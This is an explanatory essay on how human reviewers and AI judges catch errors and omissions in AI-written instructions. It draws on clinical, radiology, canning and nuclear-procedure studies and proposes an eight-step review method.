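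These judges were deliberately cheap to run and did not use extended reasoning. Letting one of them reason at length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67. A simple judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete ones. So better models and more computing help, and today's models may do better still. But both judges were still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

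### Listing the facts and checking each one

A judge can look for unsupported statements by comparing each sentence of the note with the transcript, but it has no sentence to start from when it looks for missing information. Fox and colleagues got better results by first having a model list the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note.

They tested two versions. In the first, one model lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each fact in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the second, one reasoning model follows a single long prompt to list the facts and check the note for them. The first two columns of figures in the table are scores on paired notes, and the last two are rates on single notes.

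| Method | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge on paired omissions | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check in separate steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If these rates applied to 1,000 notes, 100 of which had an omission, the single prompt would flag 37 of the incomplete notes and miss 63. It would also flag about 56 complete notes. The separate steps would flag about 25 incomplete notes and 24 complete ones, and miss about 75 incomplete notes, but they would also identify the missing fact.

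The separate steps did badly on added and altered content, as one would expect, since an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A reviewer who only ticks off required items could miss a dangerous extra step for the same reason.

Having the list accounted for less than a third of the improvement on omissions. A simple judge scored 0.57 without the list and 0.63 with it, while a system that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.79. Similarly, the chemotherapy nurses caught far more wrong-patient errors after the comparison became its own item on the form.

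An overall score for completeness also hides omissions. Notes with an omission still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for complete notes, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose overall score fell below a cut-off, with the same false-alarm rate.

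A longer list can cause more false alarms. When the system also flagged notes that lacked a less important fact, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of complete notes. A cruder program, which listed about 62 facts per consultation without grading them, flagged 98.7% of complete notes. A reviewer who checks for everything a good instruction might contain will reject nearly all of them.

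All these methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared somewhere else. In one example, an examination finding was missing from the examination section, although the doctor's conclusion still relied on it. The separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions like this, and the single prompt caught four. A careful consistency check might have found some of them, but a program that checks only whether the fact appears anywhere in the note will miss them. Instructions could pass the same kind of check even if a warning the reader needs at step two doesn't appear until page four.

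The error rates also changed on real notes. The team tried both versions on 261 notes from commercial scribes. Among the notes in which an earlier audit had found no problem, one version flagged 22.4% and the other flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, since the audit could have missed problems.

These findings all come from machine judges reading clinical notes, and people reviewing instructions may behave differently. The judges could also check each note against a transcript that contained every fact they had to look for. Reviewers of instructions often have no such source, for example when they check a chatbot's canning recipe.

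### The seven errors that no system found

Scientific papers are closer to instructions in this respect, since a reviewer has to know what a sound study would report. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems reviewed ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. The models found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so to make the test harder, he deleted important passages as well as inserting mistakes.

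The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. None caught the other seven, which were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about whether they had registered their plan in advance and whether they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

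Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the seven can't be turned into a detection rate for omissions. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and an author would have to sort through them all to find the seven or so that matched planted errors. A language model did the matching, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

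Some of the seven omissions might have been easy to find with a checklist. If a review form includes the question "Do the authors say they reported every measure?", the reviewer only has to look for the answer, without having to think of the question first.

### How many omissions people find

Fox and colleagues didn't test human readers, but they cite a small study from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that flags likely errors in AI-written medical summaries. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 38 without the system's flags and 37 with them. They compared each summary with its source and highlighted important content that the summary had left out. Without flags, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions, the figure Fox and colleagues cite, and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

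With flags, the clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. The paper also reports 79.0%, but that figure measures what the clinicians had a chance to notice, because it counts every omission the system flagged, whether or not the clinician highlighted it.

The 50.4% is a shaky estimate of how often people notice a missing warning. GPT-5 decided which sentences counted as omissions, using human-written summaries as a guide. Clinicians didn't fully agree with it, or with each other, about what was important, so some of the "missed" omissions may be differences of opinion. In one of the two sets of documents, the model labelled nearly half of all source sentences as omissions, more than 50 per document. Highlighting half of those is a very different task from noticing that a recipe lacks one line about altitude. The clinicians also knew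 to look for omissions, while ordinary reviewers may not be looking for them.

People may not be especially bad at catching omissions. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. But Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. On GitHub, human reviewers of instruction files for agents raised missing content more often than any other concern. The large gap between catching omissions and catching other errors may therefore be mostly a weakness of AI judges.

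### Writing the list before reading

These results suggest a method that a human reviewer can use, although nobody in these studies tested it on people reviewing instructions. Before opening the draft, the reviewer writes down what the task requires:

- the steps that somebody must carry out
- the conditions that change those steps, such as the patient's weight or the type of machine
- the warnings the reader needs, and the point at which they need them

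The reviewer marks the items on the list that could cause serious harm if they were missing, then searches the draft for each item separately and notes where it appears. One missing critical item is enough to hold the instruction back, however complete the rest is. The reviewer still has to read the whole draft for errors in what it includes.

Reviewers should write the list before they read the draft, because the draft can influence their idea of what complete instructions include. The bean recipe for a pressure canner gives the jar size, the pressure and the time. Someone who has just read it may well conclude that a canning recipe needs only those three things.

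The list below shows what a reviewer might draw from the USDA-based advice on canning green beans, and what they would find in that recipe.

| What the task requires | Type | In the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a pressure canner | Step | Yes |
| Set the time for the jar size | Condition | Yes, 20 minutes for pints |
| Set the pressure for the type of gauge | Condition | Only for a dial gauge |
| Raise the pressure at higher altitudes | Condition | No |
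| Check that each jar has sealed | Step | Yes |
| Don't taste food from a leaking or bulging jar | Warning | No |
| Boil the beans before eating, as a further precaution | Warning | No |

The reviewer can now easily see that the recipe doesn't mention altitude, even without understanding why altitude matters. But this works only because someone put altitude on the list. A reviewer who has never used a pressure canner might list only clean jars, fresh beans, enough heat and a tight seal, find all four in the recipe, and pass it.

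Even without the guide, a reviewer who understands pressure gauges could work out that altitude matters, though not how much pressure to add. That reasoning still requires knowledge, but of physics instead of canning.

A reviewer working from a list catches an omission only if the list includes the item and the reviewer notices it is absent, so the detection rate is the product of those two chances. If the list has 60% of the items that matter and the reviewer notices 95% of the listed items that are absent, the detection rate is 57%. Perfect checking would raise it only to 60%, while adding half of the items the list lacks would raise it to 76%.

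A model that left altitude out of a recipe may also leave it out when asked to list what the recipe needs. Models can also be worse at making lists than at judging single items. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as having a double letter. The largest model in the main series scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fitted. Those models are old, and GPT-5.1 closed almost the whole gap when it had time to reason. But reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 write better tests for computer programs, where it had to work out the requirements from a description. Listing what a recipe needs is probably more like writing those tests.

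One advantage of a written list is that other people can use it. A canning expert could spend an hour on a list for low-acid vegetables, and reviewers who know little about canning could then use it on hundreds of recipes. But if the expert lives at sea level and forgets to include altitude, all of those reviewers will miss it too.

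## The knowledge a reviewer needs

To judge an instruction, a reviewer needs to know how the domain works, which rules and facts are current, what the particular case is like, and how such instructions fail in practice. People often know a lot about one of these and very little about another. For example, a canning expert who understands pressure canners well may still leave altitude off a checklist because they haven't thought about a kitchen in the mountains.

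### Four kinds of knowledge about green beans

A reviewer who doesn't know how canning preserves food has no reason to object to boiling green beans for three hours. Memorizing the rule against a boiling water bath would help only with recipes that use one. The chatbot might instead suggest an atmospheric steam canner, which surrounds the jars with unpressurized steam. Penn State Extension warns against this method for snap beans too. A reviewer who knows that boiling water doesn't get hot enough to make canned beans safe could reject the steam canner without having read that warning, because unpressurized steam is no hotter than boiling water.

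Rules and facts go out of date faster than the science behind them. NDSU Extension, North Dakota State University's advisory service, warns that old cookbooks and recipe boxes may contain outdated and unsafe canning recipes. Language models have probably learned from some of them. A reviewer who learned canning from the same books may approve a chatbot's outdated recipe because it looks familiar. Official documents also go out of date. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Pressure Canning Summary Sheet for Judges* (2003) takes its figures from the 1994 revision of the USDA guide. USDA's *Complete Guide to Home Canning* (2015) is a later revision.

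A recipe can become riskier when the products in shops change. Pickled green beans rely on vinegar for their acidity. *Safe at home*, from Ohio State's agriculture college (CFAES), cautions that vinegar with only 4% acidity is now sometimes sold near canning supplies, although only 5% vinegar is safe for canning. A recipe that just says "white vinegar" may therefore be riskier now than when it was written.

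To check the pressure-canner recipe, a reviewer needs to know the cook's altitude and type of gauge, because the right pressure depends on both. A canning expert may not know where the cook lives, and the cook may not realize that altitude affects the pressure. Printing the full table of pressures would partly solve this, as long as the cook can tell which figure applies.

A reviewer who knows which mistakes are common knows where to look first. According to Food Safety News' *Home canning season is here* (2026), using the wrong canning method is one of the most common mistakes, so the method is worth checking before the wording of the steps. The first mistake listed in Mississippi State University Extension's *10 Home Canning Mistakes to Avoid* is using your own recipe. This matters even when the chatbot's recipe is sound, because cooks adapt recipes. Someone who has only quart jars may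 keep the 20 minutes meant for pints, which is five minutes too short for quarts. A reviewer who assumes cooks will follow the recipe exactly won't think to add a warning.

Years of practice don't necessarily teach people how a method can fail. Botulism is rare, and UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural advisory service, attributes the low number of cases to prevention. Someone who has canned beans in boiling water for 30 years without falling ill may trust the method more than a beginner would.

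Reviewers of AI-written instructions also need to know how models fail, for example by copying a drug from a sample letter into a patient's own. General training in AI may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult a language model whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who could consult the unaltered model. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

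### How much experience protects reviewers

Experience is easier to measure than knowledge, so studies usually compare people by their years or level of training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

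The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating. The group sizes are from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
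| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

Expertise is easy to undervalue when an AI system is rarely wrong. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and the radiologists' accuracy stays the same both when it is right and when it is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists would rate 78.5% of all mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 81.6%. A hospital that looked only at these totals might decide that experienced reviewers aren't worth the cost, although they are more than twice as likely to give the right rating when the system is wrong.

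The fall in accuracy isn't a precise measure of automation bias. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. So nobody knows how well they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

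*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On some scans, the AI system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

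Experience may have protected readers better in the aneurysm study because they could inspect the marked spot and decide whether it was an aneurysm. A BI-RADS rating is a broader judgment. But both studies had so few very experienced readers that the difference in results could also be due to chance.

When the AI is right, less experienced people often have more to gain from it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels, from doctors just past residency to consultant blood specialists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

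The list significantly improved the answers of physicians who weren't blood specialists, and afterwards their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The specialists, who had done well from the start, didn't improve significantly. The reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone.

When the list didn't contain the correct diagnosis, most of the benefit disappeared, and the reasoning didn't restore it. Yu and colleagues write that such lists often mislead physicians, which goes somewhat further than their analysis supports. They grouped unchanged answers with answers that got worse, and a list without the correct diagnosis could hardly have improved any answer. Their estimate is also very imprecise. Omitting the correct diagnosis multiplied the odds of not improving by about 46, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800.

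The study still gives hospitals reason to choose reviewers carefully. With the model's help, a junior doctor may match a specialist, but mostly on cases where the model gives the right answer. Their similar scores therefore don't show that the junior doctor could catch the model's mistakes.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice affected results more consistently than expertise or explanations did.

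### A trial in which review seemed to work

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a randomized trial at Stanford. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. They used the records of 107 real patients referred to a center for inherited heart disease.

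Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, and the researchers randomly chose which one could use AMIE. Both had the written test reports and the raw data, including scans and heart tracings. The cardiologist with AMIE could also read its assessment of the patient and ask it questions in a chat. Heart specialists from the center then judged the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AI.

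The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. This figure includes only the hallucinations they noticed, so without planted errors or an independent count, it can't show what share they caught. O'Sullivan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations.

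The lower error rate is stronger evidence, because the specialists who measured it didn't know who had used AMIE. It shows that cardiologists did better with the system than without it, but they could have done so by accepting a lot of good advice while still failing to catch some bad advice.

Access to the patient's data clearly helped in at least one case. Two tests had given different values for the patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. AMIE, which had no access to the test dates, concluded that one value must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. AMIE had in effect run a consistency check that raised a false alarm, and a reviewer without the chart might have accepted it.

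The cardiologists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but they were trained to read the scans and knew what the reports should contain.

They could also question the system. AMIE once described unusually prominent muscle ridges in a patient's heart, although the imaging report didn't mention any. When the cardiologist asked about them, AMIE corrected itself. This worked because the cardiologist already had a reason to doubt the statement and a report to check it against. Questioning alone is less reliable, since a model may also abandon a correct answer just because a user doubts it.

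O'Sullivan and colleagues didn't test these conditions separately, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The cardiologists also wrote their own assessments, which may have made them think harder than someone who only has to approve a finished draft.

### Whether explanations can replace knowledge

An AI system could try to supply the knowledge a reviewer lacks by explaining its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

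| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI.

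Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The figures support this in comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The group with the reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate in that format. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for this. But the benefit was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format.

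Radiologists also don't seem to have examined the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it wasn't.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. The participants knew too little to check the answers themselves. Each group had 25 participants, who each saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned more for judging them correctly.

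| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped most, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance.

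Knowing the subject made a bigger difference than seeing an explanation. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The best explanation raised the second group's accuracy to only 58.9%. The 80.0% is uncertain because it probably comes from few participants, as the researchers had chosen problems that would be too hard for most of them.

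Having their own answer may help protect people from bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong* (2026), AI advice changed people's beliefs 89% of the time in an experiment where they began with low confidence, and 44% of the time in one where they began with high confidence. But confidence isn't knowledge, and someone who has safely boiled beans for 30 years would also be hard to persuade with good advice.

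Explanations sometimes help people who can evaluate them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also notes that some studies found over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring.

### From diagnoses to instructions

In most of these studies, a reviewer judges one diagnosis for one patient. An instruction can have many steps, any of which may be wrong or missing, so the percentages may not apply to instructions.

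A study of insulin doses comes closer. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 patients and compared their choices with an expert panel's. The average difference was 1.14 units when the clinicians worked alone, 1.01 when they saw an AI system's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw which factors had influenced it. The four junior clinicians improved significantly and the four senior ones didn't, but both groups became more confident. Everyone saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

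In ten cases, the researchers showed the AI system's dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling the factors and their effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may have come from clinicians sensibly becoming less confident when the explanation made no sense.

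Wrong advice can also distort what people learn from following it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses, and then judged the drug to be more effective for them than for other patients. This happened whether or not the physicians considered the system reliable. If this also happens with instructions, a reviewer who has worked with earlier AI-written treatment plans may have learned some of the model's mistakes.

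A reviewer who vaguely senses that something is wrong with an instruction may still approve it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Reviewers of instructions probably need independent knowledge too, but one person is less likely to have all the knowledge required. A radiologist's training covers most of what matters in a mammogram, while a discharge sheet may combine drug doses, wound care, diet and exercises. A pharmacist could catch a wrong dose on the sheet but not know whether the patient should be lifting weights a week after surgery.

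## The steps of a substantive review

A pharmacist who doesn't know when a patient may lift weights can ask the surgeon, but must first notice that the question needs asking. Reviewers are less likely to overlook such questions if they work in a fixed order. Most of the eight steps below already exist in nuclear or medical practice, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI-written instructions.

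### What happens at each step

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal and conditions of use | The original request; who will follow the instruction, where and with what equipment | A sentence saying what should be true at the end, and a list of conditions | An instruction that solves a different problem |
| Form an expectation before reading | The goal, the conditions, and the reviewer's own knowledge or a trusted guide | A short written list of the expected method, steps and warnings, with rough figures | Omissions and a wrong overall method |
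| Mark the steps where an error would do harm | The draft and the list | A draft with the dangerous steps marked | Few directly, but the marks decide where the later checks go |
| Check the marked steps against outside sources | The marked steps and current guidelines, manuals or records | A source and date for each marked step, or a note that there isn't one | Wrong, outdated and invented facts |
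| Check the fit to the case | The conditions and the facts about this patient, machine or place | Corrections, or questions for someone who knows the case | Advice that is sound in general but wrong here |
| Walk through the steps with someone who would perform them | The corrected draft, a typical user and the real equipment | A list of places where the user hesitated, guessed or got stuck | Unclear wording, missing tools and impossible steps |
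| Test safely where possible | The draft, a simulator or harmless substitute, and a definition of failure | A result to compare with that definition | Faults that nobody foresaw |
| Record the decision and what nobody checked | Notes from every step | A decision to release, correct or hold, with the version, the conditions and the gaps | Later use outside the conditions |

The reviewer should get the goal from the person who asked for the instruction, because a goal stated in the draft may be a misreading of the request.

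A reviewer who forms an expectation first is using the list-then-check method with rough figures added. One who expects a child's dose of about 200 milligrams will question a dose of 2,000.

Reviewers should choose which steps to mark by how much harm an error could do, even if the steps look easy, because a model may get an easy step wrong. To judge the harm, they can ask what would happen if a number were ten times too large, and whether the reader would notice in time to undo the damage. In a plan for moving customer records, they should mark "delete the old database" but not "open the settings page".

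Checking an instruction against sources and checking whether it fits the situation often require different people. A pharmacist can confirm a drug's usual dose in a reference book, but may have to ask the ward for the patient's latest kidney results.

The reviewer should keep quiet during the walk-through. If the reviewer explains a confusing step, the user can carry it out, and nobody learns that the text alone wasn't enough.

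Before a test, the reviewer should write down what would count as failure, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. To test a rule file for a software agent, a team could run the agent on a copy of the project, without access to live data.

Corrections can create new contradictions, so the reviewer should run a quick consistency check after making the last one.

### A full review of the bean recipe

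Suppose a cook in Denver asks for a review of the pressure-canner recipe, which gives 20 minutes for pint jars at 11 pounds on a dial gauge and doesn't mention altitude.

1. The cook wants beans that will be safe to eat after months in a cupboard. She lives at about 5,280 feet and has pint jars and a canner with a dial gauge.
2. Before opening the recipe, the reviewer lists a pressure canner, a time for the jar size, a pressure for the gauge and altitude, a check of the seals, and warnings about spoiled jars. A recipe for boiling the jars in an open pot would already clash with this list.
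3. The reviewer marks the method, the time and the pressure. An error in how the cook trims the beans would do little harm.
4. Penn State Extension's figures confirm the 20 minutes. They also confirm the 11 pounds, but only up to 2,000 feet.
5. At the cook's altitude, the same figures call for 13 pounds, so the reviewer corrects the recipe. The reviewer also adds the warnings, which were on the list but not in the draft.
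6. The cook reads the recipe aloud beside the cold canner and asks whether the 20 minutes start when she lights the stove. The recipe doesn't say. In the USDA guide, the reviewer finds that timing starts when the canner reaches the right pressure. The guide also tells cooks to let steam escape for ten minutes before closing the vent, because trapped air lowers the temperature at a given pressure. The reviewer's own list had left this out.
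7. The cook does a trial run with jars of water to see whether her stove can hold 13 pounds for 20 minutes. This can't show that the beans will be safe.
8. The reviewer releases the recipe for pint jars and a dial gauge between 4,000 and 6,000 feet, names the sources, and notes that nobody has checked the gauge. If it reads two pounds too high, the cook will still be canning at 11 pounds.

Neither the altitude error nor the missing vent step is visible in the text. The reviewer found the altitude error because it was on the list, but found the missing vent step only because the cook asked a question about something else, which a different cook might not have asked.

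### How nuclear plants check emergency procedures

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to upgrade the procedures operators follow in an emergency. Its 1982 guidelines, NUREG-0899, treat written correctness, technical accuracy and usability as separate properties, and plants check them in different ways.

A checker can assess written correctness at a desk by comparing the procedure with the plant's writer's guide, which sets the format and the wording of the steps. A procedure is technically accurate if it matches the plant's technical guidelines and if the controls and instruments it mentions match those in the control room. Usability depends on the people who will follow the procedure, so operators have to try it.

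Checking technical accuracy in this sense is largely a matter of comparing against the technical guidelines, so the check is only as good as the guidelines. Engineers base the guidelines on analyses of possible accidents, which also need review. When a plant doesn't build on guidelines that the NRC has already approved, NRC reviewers examine these analyses, including whether they are complete and use suitable models.

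That last point comes from NRC's *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2014), a draft revision of the advice for staff who review plant applications. Under this draft, a plant should do a walkdown, going through the procedure on a simulator or in the plant itself, to confirm that the procedure is technically correct and that staff can complete it. A tabletop review, where people talk through the steps without the equipment, is acceptable only if a walkdown isn't possible. The plant then validates the procedures on its simulator. After any change, it has to check the content and format again, and repeat the validation if the change substantially affects tasks that matter for safety.

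Such checks can find errors that someone reading only the text would miss. In a 1988 inspection report, NRC inspectors listed discrepancies between the labels in one plant's emergency procedures and those on its control panels. An operator looking for a switch during an accident would lose time or press the wrong one. The inspectors also told the plant to repeat its tabletop review and walk-throughs, and left a further validation open until the plant's simulator was running.

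A hospital could copy the easiest part of this by comparing a discharge sheet with the actual medicine boxes. A patient may know a tablet only by the brand name on the box, while the sheet uses the generic name.

### What clinicians must be able to review

A nuclear operator's procedure has a documented technical basis, but a clinician may get advice from software without the basis for it. US law addresses this by exempting some software for health professionals from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that the software lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

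The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this version on January 29, replacing one from three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends that developers provide:

- the purpose of the software and the intended professionals and patients
- the information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
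- a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing or unexpected

For example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure could identify the practice guidelines it uses, show how the patient meets their criteria, and indicate whether any expected information is missing from the record. A clinician can then check the guidelines and whether they apply to the patient. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests prioritizing the details that matter most for the decision.

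The exemption can cover software that gathers possible aftercare instructions for a professional to assemble into discharge papers, but not software that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers.

The condition allows clinicians to review a recommendation but can't ensure that they do. The radiologists could have read GPT-4's reasoning, but they followed its correct diagnoses about as often when that reasoning was wrong as when it was right.

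Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails FDA's condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its output. Hospitals may still be able to use such software, but FDA regulates it as a device. One of the agency's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, FDA continues to oversee it.

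FDA's 2022 guidance had discussed urgency under another of the four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that moving this discussion didn't change FDA's overall approach, and that FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical. A developer can easily classify a prediction for the next 24 hours, but may struggle with one for the next week.

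The agency also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a single 2004 conference paper. That evidence is thin, but the rule doesn't depend on it, because a clinician with 30 seconds can't check a guideline, however sceptical they are.

Nuclear plants avoid this problem by reviewing emergency procedures long before an emergency. A hospital could do the same with AI-written instructions for treating a severe allergic reaction. Staff would review the text on a quiet day and keep the approved version at hand, so during an emergency they would only have to check that it fits the patient. This wouldn't work if a chatbot wrote a new version for each emergency.

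### Prompts that make reviewers stop and think

Many reviewers will read the draft before forming any expectation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt at that stage could still make people more critical. They recruited 214 people online and gave each five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it.

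The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans. One plan had an incorrect step, another lacked an essential step, and the third had irrelevant steps. The errors carried over into the drafts, so comparing a draft with its plan wouldn't reveal them. Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. They then went through one of four conditions, rated the output again and wrote feedback on any problems.

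| Condition | People | What they did before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Clicked a button to proceed |
| Assumptions | 45 | Picked at least one step and identified what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Ghosh and colleagues defined over-reliance as accepting an output that contained a planted error. It was least common with the assumptions prompt and most common with the what-if prompt, a statistically significant difference. No prompt led to significantly less over-reliance than just clicking the button. The paper calls the assumptions prompt the most effective, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it is better than no prompt.

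A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the unadjusted results. The assumptions group was the most accurate before adjustment, but the adjusted analysis reverses the ranking of all four groups, with accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt and 52% with no prompt. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, while the unadjusted figures make them look harder. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case it would also favour the assumptions prompt. Readers can't tell from the paper which set of results is right.

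Separate interviews with 12 people give a better idea of how such a prompt might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step of the plan and noticed that the AI had apparently assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. The prompts also led several people to return to source material they had barely looked at.

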